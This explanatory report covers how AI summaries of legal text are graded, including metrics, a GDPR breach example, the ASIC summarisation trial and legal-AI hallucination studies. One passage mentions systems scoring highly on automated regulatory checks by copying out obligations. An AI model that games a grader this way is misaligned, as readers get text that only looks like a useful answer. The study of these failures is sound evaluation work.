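# Faithfulness, Relevance and Completeness: How AI Summaries of Legal and Regulatory Text Are Graded

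## What graders of legal summaries measure

A legal summary condenses a legal text, such as a statute, a regulator's rulebook, a contract or a court judgment, for someone who lacks the time or training to read the original. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of these summaries, and the people who rely on them need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Grading involves a source text, a summary, a reader with a question or purpose, and a human or automated grader.

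In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion, arguing that what a summary should be like depends on its purpose as well as its source. She treated purpose (the situation, the audience and the use) as the basis for evaluation. In law, for example, *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) compares how the same Swiss criminal judgments are summarised for a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney, who may reasonably want different things from a summary.

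Much of the research is about grading answers to explicit questions about legal documents, not summaries in the narrow sense. The tasks overlap, since an answer drawn from one document is effectively a summary of the parts relevant to the question. But an explicit question makes it much easier to decide what the text should include, so results for answers may not apply to summaries without a stated purpose.

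### Faithfulness, relevance, completeness and correctness

Suppose a licensed firm must report a material incident to the regulator within 72 hours, unless section 9 of the regulation exempts it. The firm may also inform its customers. Section 9 exempts firms with fewer than ten employees. A compliance officer at a firm of eight people wants to know whether the firm has to report last night's outage, and by when.

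Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the statements in a summary, regardless of what the summary leaves out. If the source sets a deadline of 72 hours, a summary that gives it as 48 hours is unfaithful on that point.

Relevance is how closely the statements bear on the question or purpose. A sentence about the regulator's annual statistics is irrelevant to this officer, even if it is accurate.

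Completeness is the degree to which the summary contains everything the question or purpose requires. A summary that gives the deadline but omits the section 9 exemption is incomplete, and in this case leaving it out reverses the answer.

A statement in a summary is correct if it is true, as a lawyer would judge it. For example, if a summary gives a deadline of 72 hours based on the old text of a law, but the legislature cut the deadline to 24 hours last month, the statement is faithful to the old text but incorrect.

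Graders often apply these tests to one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement from the summary that someone can check on its own. For example, "Firms must report within 72 hours and may tell their customers" contains two claims.

A summary can be faithful to its source or factually correct without being both. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary that the source does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. In one example, a summary of a news article about a London mayoral candidate gives the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but not stated in the article. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of AI tools for legal research, includes the opposite case. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as current law on abortion restrictions,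 relying on a real decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

Studies define these labels differently. Computer scientists call a response "grounded" if it keeps to the documents supplied, which is close to faithfulness. Magesh and colleagues use the word only for responses based on the law in force. They require a "correct" response to be relevant to the query but allow it to be partial, so their measure of correctness includes some relevance but not completeness.

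### Two meanings of "relevance"

"Relevance" is a confusing term because much of the research on summaries defines it without reference to a reader's question. In *SummEval*, a widely used benchmark of news summaries, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people rate each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency there roughly means faithfulness, and relevance means "selection of important content from the source", with penalties for redundancy and excess. The raters were given the article and its summaries, but no question.

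These definitions are still in use. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses all four criteria. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copies the wording for relevance and consistency into its instructions for grading summaries of US government reports, which are close to regulatory text.

A formal version shows what this notion leaves out. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, treats a text as a distribution over small units of information. If S(u) is the share of the summary that goes to unit u, and D(u) the share of the document, then

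Relevance = Σ S(u) · log D(u), summed over all units.

The score is high when the summary concentrates on the topics that take up most of the document. For a rulebook that is 90% about licence fees and 10% about incident reporting, a summary entirely about fees scores −0.15 and one entirely about incident reporting scores −3.32, using base-2 logarithms. The compliance officer needs the summary about incident reporting, even though it scores lower. Peyrard accounts for the reader in a separate quantity, "informativeness", which depends on what the reader already knows and can also represent a query.

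Work on question answering uses "relevance" differently. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for grading systems that look up documents before answering, defines a relevant answer as one that addresses the question asked. Its measure also penalises incomplete answers, so it mixes relevance with completeness. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a legal grader that takes a document, a question and an answer, scores correctness and relevance, and checks for omissions separately.

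Researchers on legal search met the same ambiguity earlier. *On the concept of relevance in legal information retrieval* (van Opijnen and Santos, 2017) identifies five dimensions of relevance, including "situational" relevance, a document's usefulness for the task at hand, and "domain" relevance, its importance to the legal community. A landmark judgment can have high domain relevance but be useless for the matter a lawyer is working on.

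From here on, "importance" means how central a piece of content is to the source, and "relevance" means only how much it bears on the question or purpose. A SummEval relevance score is therefore an importance score. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures completeness against a list of "key facts", which are short statements of essential information. The facts are chosen using categories typical of the document type, such as recommendations and financial information for a government report. A summary that covers every fact on such a list could still omit a provision that a particular reader needs.

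### Why legal text is hard to summarise

Summaries usually drop qualifications, but in legal text the qualifications often determine the outcome. Without "unless section 9 exempts it", the reporting rule becomes harsher. Replacing a defined term can also change the meaning. If section 2 defines "material incident" to exclude outages of under an hour, a summary that substitutes "serious problem" loses the test that the firm must apply. Cross-references spread a rule over several places, so a summariser working from one section may not have the whole rule.

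A summary can also misstate the law by changing one word. In a regulation, an obligation is a sentence that requires someone to do, or not do, something. "Must report" creates an obligation but "may inform" does not, so a summary that changes "may" to "must" adds a legal duty that isn't in the regulation.

Van Opijnen and Santos point out that a statute is the law itself, not a description of it. A loose paraphrase of a news story can still serve because the events exist apart from the article, but a statute has no separate set of facts that a reader could use to correct a loose paraphrase. Legal texts also change through overlapping amendments, and some have more authority than others, so a summariser can restate a provision perfectly and still have the wrong version, or a provision that a higher source displaces.

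In a judgment, it can also be hard to tell whose view a passage reports, because the court sets out the parties' arguments, and often a lower court's reasoning, alongside its own conclusions. Magesh and colleagues give the example of *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a case about the online game Second Life. Westlaw's AI research tool answered that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property protection for content they made, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Nearly all the words in the answer matched the passage, so a grader who checked only for matching words could miss the error.

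### Kinds of grader

Human graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale for each. Fabbri and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 5. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, three annotators with formal Swiss legal training used 7-point scales to rate the inclusion of key facts and of legal reasoning. The experts in this literature are not always lawyers. Those in Fabbri and colleagues' study had written about summarisation.

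A word-overlap score compares a summary with a reference summary written by an expert. The best known, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that the two share. Such scores are easy to compute but can miss a change in meaning. Changing "must" to "may" in "A firm must report a material incident within 72 hours" removes the obligation but leaves nine of the ten words the same. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) reports that researchers have found ROUGE and a related score, BLEU, inadequate for legal summaries and have moved towards checking individual facts. BERTScore, a later variant, measures similarity in meaning instead of counting exact matches, but it still needs a reference summary.

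An entailment model estimates the probability that one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Given the reporting rule and the claim "firms have three days to report", a good model should return a high probability of support, even though the words "three days" don't appear in the rule. The method is "reference-free" because it compares the claim with the source and needs no reference summary.

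An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade another model's output. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that receives the criteria, the text to grade and sometimes a reference, and returns a result, often with an explanation. The judge can score one summary at a time, pick the better of two or rank a list.

Haldar and colleagues follow a common scoring procedure, which averages the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each. If the model puts 30% on 3, 60% on 4 and 10% on 5, the average is 3.8, which rounds to 4. The definition in the prompt matters more than the criterion's name. For example, a judge prompted with the SummEval definition of relevance is told to grade importance.

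### Precision, recall and F1

Many graders reduce a summary to a list of items and calculate its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the summary's items that are required, and recall is the share of the required items that the summary includes. Say the officer's question requires four points, and a summary makes five points, including three of the required four. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. When the question determines which items are required, precision is a rough measure of relevance and recall is a rough measure of completeness.

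F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. A summary that contains one of ten required points and nothing else has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

### Measuring agreement between graders

An automated score is useful only if it agrees with a competent reader's judgment. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) uses "fidelity" to mean how closely a metric matches the way legal experts assess quality. Researchers measure fidelity with two kinds of statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same grader.

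Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their order. If a lawyer gives four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a program gives them 10, 20, 30 and 90, the order is identical and Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is about 0.90 because the program's last two scores are 60 points apart and the others are 10 apart. Kendall's tau, another rank measure, depends on how many pairs of summaries both graders put in the same order.

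Correlation doesn't detect a constant error. If the lawyer scores three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and the program scores them 3, 4 and 5, both coefficients are a perfect 1, even though the scores never match. Fabbri and colleagues correlated average scores for whole summarising systems, which helps a developer choose between systems but is less useful for judging whether to trust the score for a single summary.

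Agreement statistics compare the grades that different graders assign. Raw agreement is the percentage of items to which two graders give the same grade, and it overstates their consistency when one grade is much more common than the others. Suppose two reviewers check 100 claims, and each marks 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported. If they assigned those grades at random, they would agree on about 82 claims. If they actually agree on 86, that is only about four more than chance would produce, and only three of the ten claims each reviewer marked as unsupported are the same.

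Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Here that is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The gap between 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.22 is important in legal grading, where the rare unsupported claim is usually the one that matters. Magesh and colleagues publish both raw agreement and kappa for their own reviewers.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and to ordered scales, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one. It is 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value suggests systematic disagreement. Suppose two lawyers rate three summaries, giving the first 1 and 2, the second 3 and 3, and the third 4 and 5. They match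 exactly only once, but alpha is 0.83 when disagreements are weighted by their squared size, because the lawyers' disagreements are small compared with the spread of the ratings.

The same statistics also measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often human reviewers of the same text give the same grade. An automated grader's agreement with lawyers means little unless we know how well the lawyers agree with each other.

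## How a summary can be accurate and still miss the question

Two reviewers can agree on every claim in a summary without checking whether the summary answers the reader's question. Two neighbouring articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, make this mistake easy.

Suppose an employee of an online retailer leaves a work laptop on a train. The laptop holds the names, addresses and order histories of several thousand customers. Its disk is strongly encrypted, nobody outside the firm has the password, and the retailer has a backup. A manager asks whether the firm has to tell its customers.

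### What the law requires

Article 33 requires a firm that controls personal data to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The firm doesn't have to do this if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. If it notifies late, it must explain the delay. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

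Article 34 is about telling the people whose data the firm has lost, and the threshold is higher. Under the first paragraph, which GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces, the firm must tell them without undue delay when the breach is likely to result in a "high risk" to their rights and freedoms. There is no 72-hour limit. The third paragraph then removes the duty in three situations:

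- The firm had already applied protective measures, such as encryption, that make the data unintelligible to anyone without authorised access.
- The firm has since taken steps that make the high risk no longer likely to materialise.
- Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, in which case the firm must inform people in some equally effective way, such as a public announcement.

The fourth paragraph, which appears in VeraSafe's *Article 34 EU GDPR*, also lets the regulator order a firm to tell people if the regulator thinks a high risk is likely, or decide that one of the exceptions applies.

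So the answer to the manager is no, as long as the encryption keeps the files unreadable. Thomas Helbing's *Communication to Data Subjects (Article 34 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, gives state-of-the-art encryption as its example of adequate protection. If the employee had taped the password to the lid, anyone who picked up the laptop could read the files, and the exception wouldn't apply.

These articles may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Firms would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles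 its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). As of 3 November, no right or obligation had changed (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), so the limit is still 72 hours and a summary that gives it as 96 is incorrect.

### Four summaries of the same two articles

Here are four short summaries that the manager might receive.

Summary A: "A firm must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it notifies late, it must give reasons."

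Summary B: "The firm must tell every affected customer within 72 hours, even if the laptop was encrypted."

Summary C: "The firm must tell affected customers without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to their rights and freedoms. It must describe the breach in clear and plain language."

Summary D: "No, as long as the encryption makes the data unintelligible to anyone without authorised access. The firm must tell customers about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk, unless the data was encrypted in this way. The regulator can still order the firm to tell them if it thinks a high risk is likely."

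To grade completeness, a reviewer first has to decide what the question requires. Three points seem reasonable here: the high-risk threshold, the encryption exception and the regulator's power to overrule the firm. Another lawyer might drop the last one, or add a warning about the password.

| Summary | Faithful? | Relevant? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: notifying the regulator | Yes | No | No (0 of 3 points) |
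| B: telling customers, with the law wrong | No | Yes | No (0 of 3 points) |
| C: telling customers, without the exception | Yes | Yes | No (1 of 3 points) |
| D: telling customers, with the exception | Yes | Yes | Yes (3 of 3 points) |

Summary A would pass any check against the source, because Article 33 supports all of it. But it describes a different duty, owed to someone else. That duty probably doesn't apply to this retailer, since losing a well-encrypted laptop with a backup is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A manager in a hurry could easily see "72 hours" and start drafting a letter to customers.

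Summary B is entirely about the manager's question but gets the law wrong twice. It takes the 72-hour limit from Article 33, where it applies to notifying the regulator, and it reverses the encryption exception. B gets no completeness credit for the exception because the reader doesn't learn what it is, though a grader that only checks whether encryption is mentioned might give credit.

Summary C's failure is the hardest to notice. Article 34 supports both of its sentences, and both are about telling customers. A careful reader might work out that encryption lowers the risk enough to put the breach below the threshold, but the manager wanted the summary to settle that. Most people who had just lost several thousand customer records would conclude from it that they had to write to everyone.

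A strict reviewer could reasonably argue that C is unfaithful because the first paragraph of Article 34 is subject to the third, so leaving out the exception misstates the rule. But if faithfulness covers only the statements a summary contains, the missing exception belongs under completeness. Reviewers need to settle this before they start. Otherwise, one may mark C down twice for the omission while another marks it down once, and they will seem to disagree about the law.

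### Why one grade doesn't predict another

Summary A is faithful but irrelevant, and Summary B is relevant but unfaithful, so a summary can have either quality without the other. Summary C is faithful and relevant but still incomplete.

Completeness doesn't guarantee faithfulness or relevance either. If someone pasted Articles 33 and 34 in full, the manager would have all three required points and no false statements, but most of the text would be irrelevant to the question. If someone added "The firm must also inform the police" to Summary D, it would still contain all three points, but it would also include a duty that neither article imposes.

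Averaging the grades hides these differences. With one mark for each "yes", A and B both get one out of three, even though A leaves the question open and B answers it wrongly. C gets two out of three, yet a manager who trusted either B or C would probably send several thousand letters that the law doesn't require.

### Where accurate but irrelevant summaries come from

An accurate summary of any kind of text can miss the point. Mule Design's *Summary Judgment* quotes journalist Rick Polito's 1998 television listing for *The Wizard of Oz*, in which a girl arrives in a surreal landscape, kills the first person she meets and then joins three strangers to kill again. The joke works because nothing in it is exactly false. Accurate summaries of legal text can miss the point in at least four ways.

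The simplest reason a summary misses the question is that nobody gave the model one. The GDPR has 99 articles, and the manager's problem concerns part of one of them. Someone who uploads the whole regulation and types "summarise this" will get an overview of data protection principles, individual rights and fines, and may get one line about breaches. SearchResearch (2025), a blog about online research, recommends telling the model at least who the summary is for and its purpose, since a good explanation of *Moby-Dick* depends on who is listening. For a legal question, the reader's situation matters as much as their identity. "For a retailer that has lost an encrypted laptop" narrows the task far more than "for a manager" does.

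The model may also be given the question but interpret it too broadly. It treats "Do we have to tell our customers?" as "What must a firm do after a data breach?", and Summary A is a fair start on an answer to that. A broad reading isn't always a mistake. A good lawyer might well mention the regulator to this manager, who may not know that the duty exists, but would answer the question about customers first.

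A third cause is that the model follows the source's emphasis instead of the reader's need. Article 33 comes first, sets a specific deadline, and is longer than Article 34. The encryption exception is one of three items in the third paragraph of Article 34. A summary that covers each part of the text in proportion to its length will include plenty about notifying the regulator and little or nothing about encryption. That summary would do well on Peyrard's importance score. The problem is worse for legal text than for news. A news story usually opens with its main point, but a statute tends to state the general rule first and the exceptions later, and a reader with a specific problem often needs an exception.

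Finally, the model may copy the source to avoid errors. Copied text rarely misstates the source, so it does well on faithfulness, but the reader still has to interpret it. The manager reads that "the controller shall communicate the personal data breach to the data subject" and has to figure out that the retailer is the controller and the customers are the data subjects. Copying can also leave out relevant text. A summary that copies the first paragraph of Article 34 but not the third has the same omission as Summary C. Automated scores can encourage copying, and some systems have scored highly on regulatory questions by copying out obligations.

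Summary A could result from a missing question, a broad reading or the prominence of Article 33, and it's hard to tell which from the summary alone. One way to find out is to change one thing at a time. If the manager types in the exact question and the model still leads with the regulator, the missing question wasn't the only cause.

### The ASIC trial of 2024

The best-known test of these problems at a regulator took place in Australia in early 2024, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, hired Amazon Web Services (AWS) to test whether a language model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Meta's Llama2-70B summarised five submissions, and ten ASIC staff did the same. Five ASIC employees then scored the summaries without knowing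 that a machine had written some of them.

Information Age (2024) reported that the human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the model's scored 35 (47%). The model did worse on every criterion.

The assessors' comments are more useful than the totals because they show what kinds of failure the scores combined. *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at*, on interest.co.nz, quotes many of them from the AWS report. The comments also show that the summaries were supposed to pick out references to ASIC, recommendations, and calls for more regulation of auditors and consultants, so the lack of a specific question can't explain the failures.

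Many of the complaints were about relevance. Under the heading for references to ASIC, one assessor found "a lot of extraneous information" that had nothing to do with ASIC, even indirectly. Another called a summary that copied safely from its source "wordy and pointless" because it was "just repeating what was in the submission". In one case the model added analysis that wasn't in the document and didn't serve the purpose, while the human summary said that there were no references to ASIC. That short answer was what the reader needed, but a grader that rewards coverage of the source would have trouble recognising this.

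Other comments were about completeness. The model missed much of one submission's commentary on ASIC, including a passage under the heading "corporate regulator". One assessor expected a summary to focus on the submission's 11 key points, but didn't find that level of detail.

One complaint doesn't fit the idea that models follow the source's emphasis. A summary opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, although neither the inquiry nor the submission focused on procurement. No one has explained why the summary began there.

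The comments also show how an irrelevant passage can become a false one. The model listed recommendations from an attachment with the submission's own, and the assessor noted that this was "not accurate and may cause misunderstanding". The recommendations were presumably real, but listing them under that heading implied that the submission had made them. A grader that checks each sentence of a summary against the source, without looking at the heading, could pass every sentence and miss the error.

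ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the model's output "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", and that the human summaries had extracted nuance and substance. But the AWS draft report found misleading information in some of the model's summaries. Both accounts are compatible with the comments, which describe a few outright errors and a lot of useless text. The assessors generally agreed that the model's summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts or because the original was clearer. One said they would simply go back to the submission.

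### How much the trial still tells us

ASIC thought the trial's conditions had limited the model's performance. The team spent only one week adjusting the model and its prompts, and AWS noted that promising new models came out during the trial. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* quotes ASIC's lessons, which include careful prompt design and closer work between subject experts and data scientists. ASIC then dropped the experiment, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*.

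Five submissions are too few to estimate how often a model makes a particular kind of mistake. The blinding was also imperfect, since three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial. An assessor who recognises machine-written prose may mark it more harshly. The results also may not carry over to statutes. A submission to an inquiry advocates a position, with a central argument and a list of recommendations, while the difficulty in a statute is more often an exception or a defined term.

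Llama 2 is also several generations old, so the total scores of 81% against 47% are very weak evidence of what AI can do today. The complaints are still more useful, because they describe ways a summary can fail regardless of the model.

Later comparisons have favoured AI. The Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025 compared commercial legal AI tools with a baseline set by lawyers on several tasks, and the tools scored higher on document summarisation. A follow-up report that October covered legal research, where AI products again scored higher, but it didn't repeat the summarisation test. The gap between these results and ASIC's is too large for better models alone to explain. The documents, instructions and scoring were all different, and the tools in the Vals report were built for legal work, whereas ASIC had a general-purpose model and a week to adapt it.

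A higher total score doesn't show that the relevance problem has gone away, either. Readers would need separate scores for faithfulness, relevance and completeness on the same documents to know whether newer tools still make the "strange choices about what to highlight" that ASIC reported.

### What Canadian courts ask of AI summaries

The choice of what to include matters even more when the reader is a judge, who may rely on a summary to decide which parts of a long file to read closely. In June 2026 Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, said that AI might be used to summarise documents but should never be used to analyse the facts and the law, according to CFJC Today. Summary and analysis are hard to separate, because whoever summarises a witness statement has to decide which facts matter, and that depends on the legal issue.

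The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. The first edition, from 2024, was meant to raise awareness of the risks. The new one encourages judges to use AI within limits, and its appendix lists examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses, as Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. A week later, the legal ethics columnist Amy Salyzyn wrote a column about one feature of the guidelines, *Summarize This?* (2026).

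The guidelines put most of the duty of transparency on courts as institutions. A court should be ready to explain how it has evaluated, approved, governed and secured its AI systems, what they do, and what safeguards and oversight apply. This wording does not specify what an evaluation should test. A court could check a summarising tool for invented facts, find none, and describe that evaluation truthfully without having checked whether the summaries identify the issues the judge has to decide. To test the selection of content as well as accuracy, the evaluation would need some cases for which a lawyer had listed in advance what the summary should contain.

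Individual judges don't normally have to disclose that they used an AI tool, just as they don't have to disclose a law clerk's help. Mach describes this as treating AI like other tools and support staff. On appeal, the losing party can point to a false statement in the judge's reasons, but if an undisclosed AI summary left out the party's best argument and the judge gave it little attention, the reasons may not show why.

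In Canadian Lawyer's survey of the country's courts, eleven said that the council's principles shape how their judges approach generative AI. One court lets its clerks use AI summaries to navigate a case or judge its relevance, but not to cite them. The ban on citing keeps errors in a summary from reaching a judgment directly, but it does less about omissions. If a misleading summary leads a clerk to open a case, the clerk will soon find the mistake. But a clerk who sets a case aside because the summary left out the relevant holding will probably never look at it again.

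## Checking whether the source supports each statement

Min and colleagues point out that many summarisation benchmarks test only faithfulness. The usual method is to split a summary into claims and check each one against the source. This catches many invented facts, but a summary of a legal text can pass and still misstate the rule.

### How the check works

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, publish a full set of instructions for an LLM judge that does this. They wrote it for answers to questions about workplace emails, but the steps would be the same for a statute:

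1. Split the answer into individual claims.
2. Search the source passages for evidence on each claim.
3. Mark each claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total, counting partial support as half.

The simplest version has no half credit:

Faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

If the source fully supports seven of an answer's ten claims, partially supports two and doesn't support one, the answer scores 0.7 on the simple formula and (7 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.8 with half credit for partial support.

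Splitting a summary into separate claims can introduce mistakes before anyone judges the claims. If the splitter separates "firms must report within 72 hours" from "unless section 9 exempts them", it creates an unconditional claim that the source doesn't support, even though the summary was right.

The search for evidence can also fail. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) applied the method to the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results, checking roughly 98,000 claims against the full text of the pages they cited. About 11% of the claims failed. No cited page mentioned 7% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The study labels the first group "omitted", meaning missing from the source, not from the summary. But the researchers hadn't collected the text of user-generated pages. If those pages supported every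 claim that relied on them, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3%, so up to half of the apparent errors might be due only to missing evidence. A legal grader would have the same problem if someone uploaded a regulation without its schedules.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model returns a probability, so the developer sets a threshold, and any claim above it counts as supported. Suppose a summary makes three claims and the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.72 and 0.45. The summary scores 1.0 with a threshold of 0.4, 0.67 with 0.5, and 0.33 with 0.8. A lower threshold accepts more good paraphrases but also more unsupported claims. The sensible way to choose a threshold is to try several on claims that lawyers have already graded, preferably from the same kind of document.

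The choice of model can matter even more. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tried two entailment models on short hotel summaries. The older one gave almost every summary a probability close to 0 or 1, and its scores correlated with human judgments at only 0.08. A newer model, trained on more data, reached 0.67. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem with the older model, because few of its scores were in the middle.

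An LLM judge can follow more detailed instructions, such as a list of acceptable paraphrases, than an entailment model can. When Min and colleagues compared several automated graders with human labels, an LLM-based method did best on faithfulness for four of six document types, including government reports.

But the instructions leave a lot to the judge's discretion. One checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) accepts claims that are "reasonably implied by the source", and lawyers often disagree about what a provision implies. Sutradhar and colleagues tell their judge to count common knowledge as supported, which is sensible for office emails but risky for law. Many people believe that a contract has to be in writing, and a judge that treated this as common knowledge would pass the claim without evidence.

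People find these decisions difficult too. In Min and colleagues' study, agreement among crowd workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.58 when they decided whether a document supported a summary sentence, compared with 0.79 when they decided whether a summary sentence contained a given key fact. The first task was harder even though workers could read AI-written arguments on both sides. They had to find evidence in a long document, while the second task only required comparing two short statements.

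### A perfect score for the wrong summary

Summary A in the data-breach example explained when to notify the regulator, although the manager had asked about telling customers. It makes three claims:

- A firm must notify the authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
- Where feasible, it must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.
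- If it notifies late, it must give reasons.

Article 33 supports all three statements, so the score is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0. Summary C, which leaves out the encryption exception, also scores 1.0, and so does Summary D, the only one that answers the question. The check rejects Summary B, which gets the law wrong, but it can't rank the other three. Sutradhar and colleagues give their judge the question along with the answer, but the scoring rule doesn't depend on the question.

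Some grading instructions explicitly exclude omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt for a judge that compares AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The prompt states that "Omissions are NOT errors" and that the judge should flag things that are wrong, "not things that are missing".

Fox and colleagues also tested a simpler judge that checked only faithfulness and answered yes or no. It flagged 84% of notes in which they had added or altered something, but only 9.6% of notes in which they had removed a fact, close to the 8.9% of error-free notes it flagged. Deleting the exclusion from the longer prompt didn't help; the prompt had to tell the judge to look for omissions.

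Leaving omissions out of the faithfulness score separates unsupported statements from missing information, but completeness then needs its own score. Sutradhar and colleagues measure both. On one set of questions about a software project, a system's answers averaged 0.89 for faithfulness and 0.41 for completeness. Someone who saw only the faithfulness score would think the system was nearly ready to use.

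Some checklists in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* are less strict about the separation. Revised versions add a check for misleading omissions. They also add a check for whether the answer preserves the source's certainty, because under the old wording an answer could state a hedged claim as fact. Both checks would be useful for legal summaries, as long as the grader doesn't count an omission twice.

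### Where the check fails on legal text

Like the *Bragg* answer, another that Magesh and colleagues examined presented a party's position as the court's. Westlaw's AI research tool reported that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognised a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3583, as unconstitutional. The defendant made that argument, and the appeals court rejected it. A grader that retrieves only the paragraph describing the argument may pass the claim. To catch the error, it also needs the court's response, which may be several pages later.

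A dropped condition is easier to find, but a grader may also excuse it more readily. Suppose a lease says, "The tenant may leave on two months' notice if the landlord has failed to make repairs", and the summary says, "The tenant may leave on two months' notice". Every word of the summary appears in the lease. A good entailment model should still reject the claim, because a conditional right doesn't imply an unconditional one. But an LLM judge told to tolerate loose paraphrase may accept it.

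*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI search answers and the pages they cite, uses a five-level scale, arguing that a choice between "supported" and "not supported" misses claims that have lost a critical qualifier. The extra levels help a reviewer see what went wrong, but they don't solve the problem if the grader then averages the scores. If partial support earns half credit, a missing condition in one claim of a ten-claim summary lowers the average by only 0.05.

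Sometimes the exception is in another section. Section 12 of a statute might require employers to pay overtime after 40 hours, while section 31 says that section 12 doesn't apply to managers. The claim "employers must pay overtime after 40 hours" matches section 12 exactly. A grader that sees only section 12 can reasonably mark the claim as supported, but the reader still gets the wrong rule. Following the cross-references in section 12 may not help, because often the exception refers to the rule but the rule doesn't refer to the exception. The grader has to search the whole statute for provisions that mention section 12.

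The source may also describe law that is no longer in force. In a response to Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour. The court described that law but struck it down in the same decision. A grader with the full text could catch this error. To catch a repeal or an overruling that appears only in a later document, it also needs the date of the text and a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case.

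### Correct answers with the wrong citation

A true statement of law can come with a citation that doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A "yes" answer that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and "grounded". One that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, is correct but "misgrounded". One that cites nothing is "ungrounded".

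"Hallucination-Free?" counts an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as "incomplete", a narrower idea than completeness as defined in this report. Reviewers with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, because the researchers considered adherence to legal authority too important to let AI tools check their own answers. On a sample of 48, an additional reviewer, working only from the written criteria, gave the same final grade 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

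The study tested three commercial tools and GPT-4 on 202 legal research questions, including bar exam problems, questions about recently changed law and questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool answered about 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six. It gave incomplete answers to 62% because it could search only the company's own practice guides. GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated on 43%.

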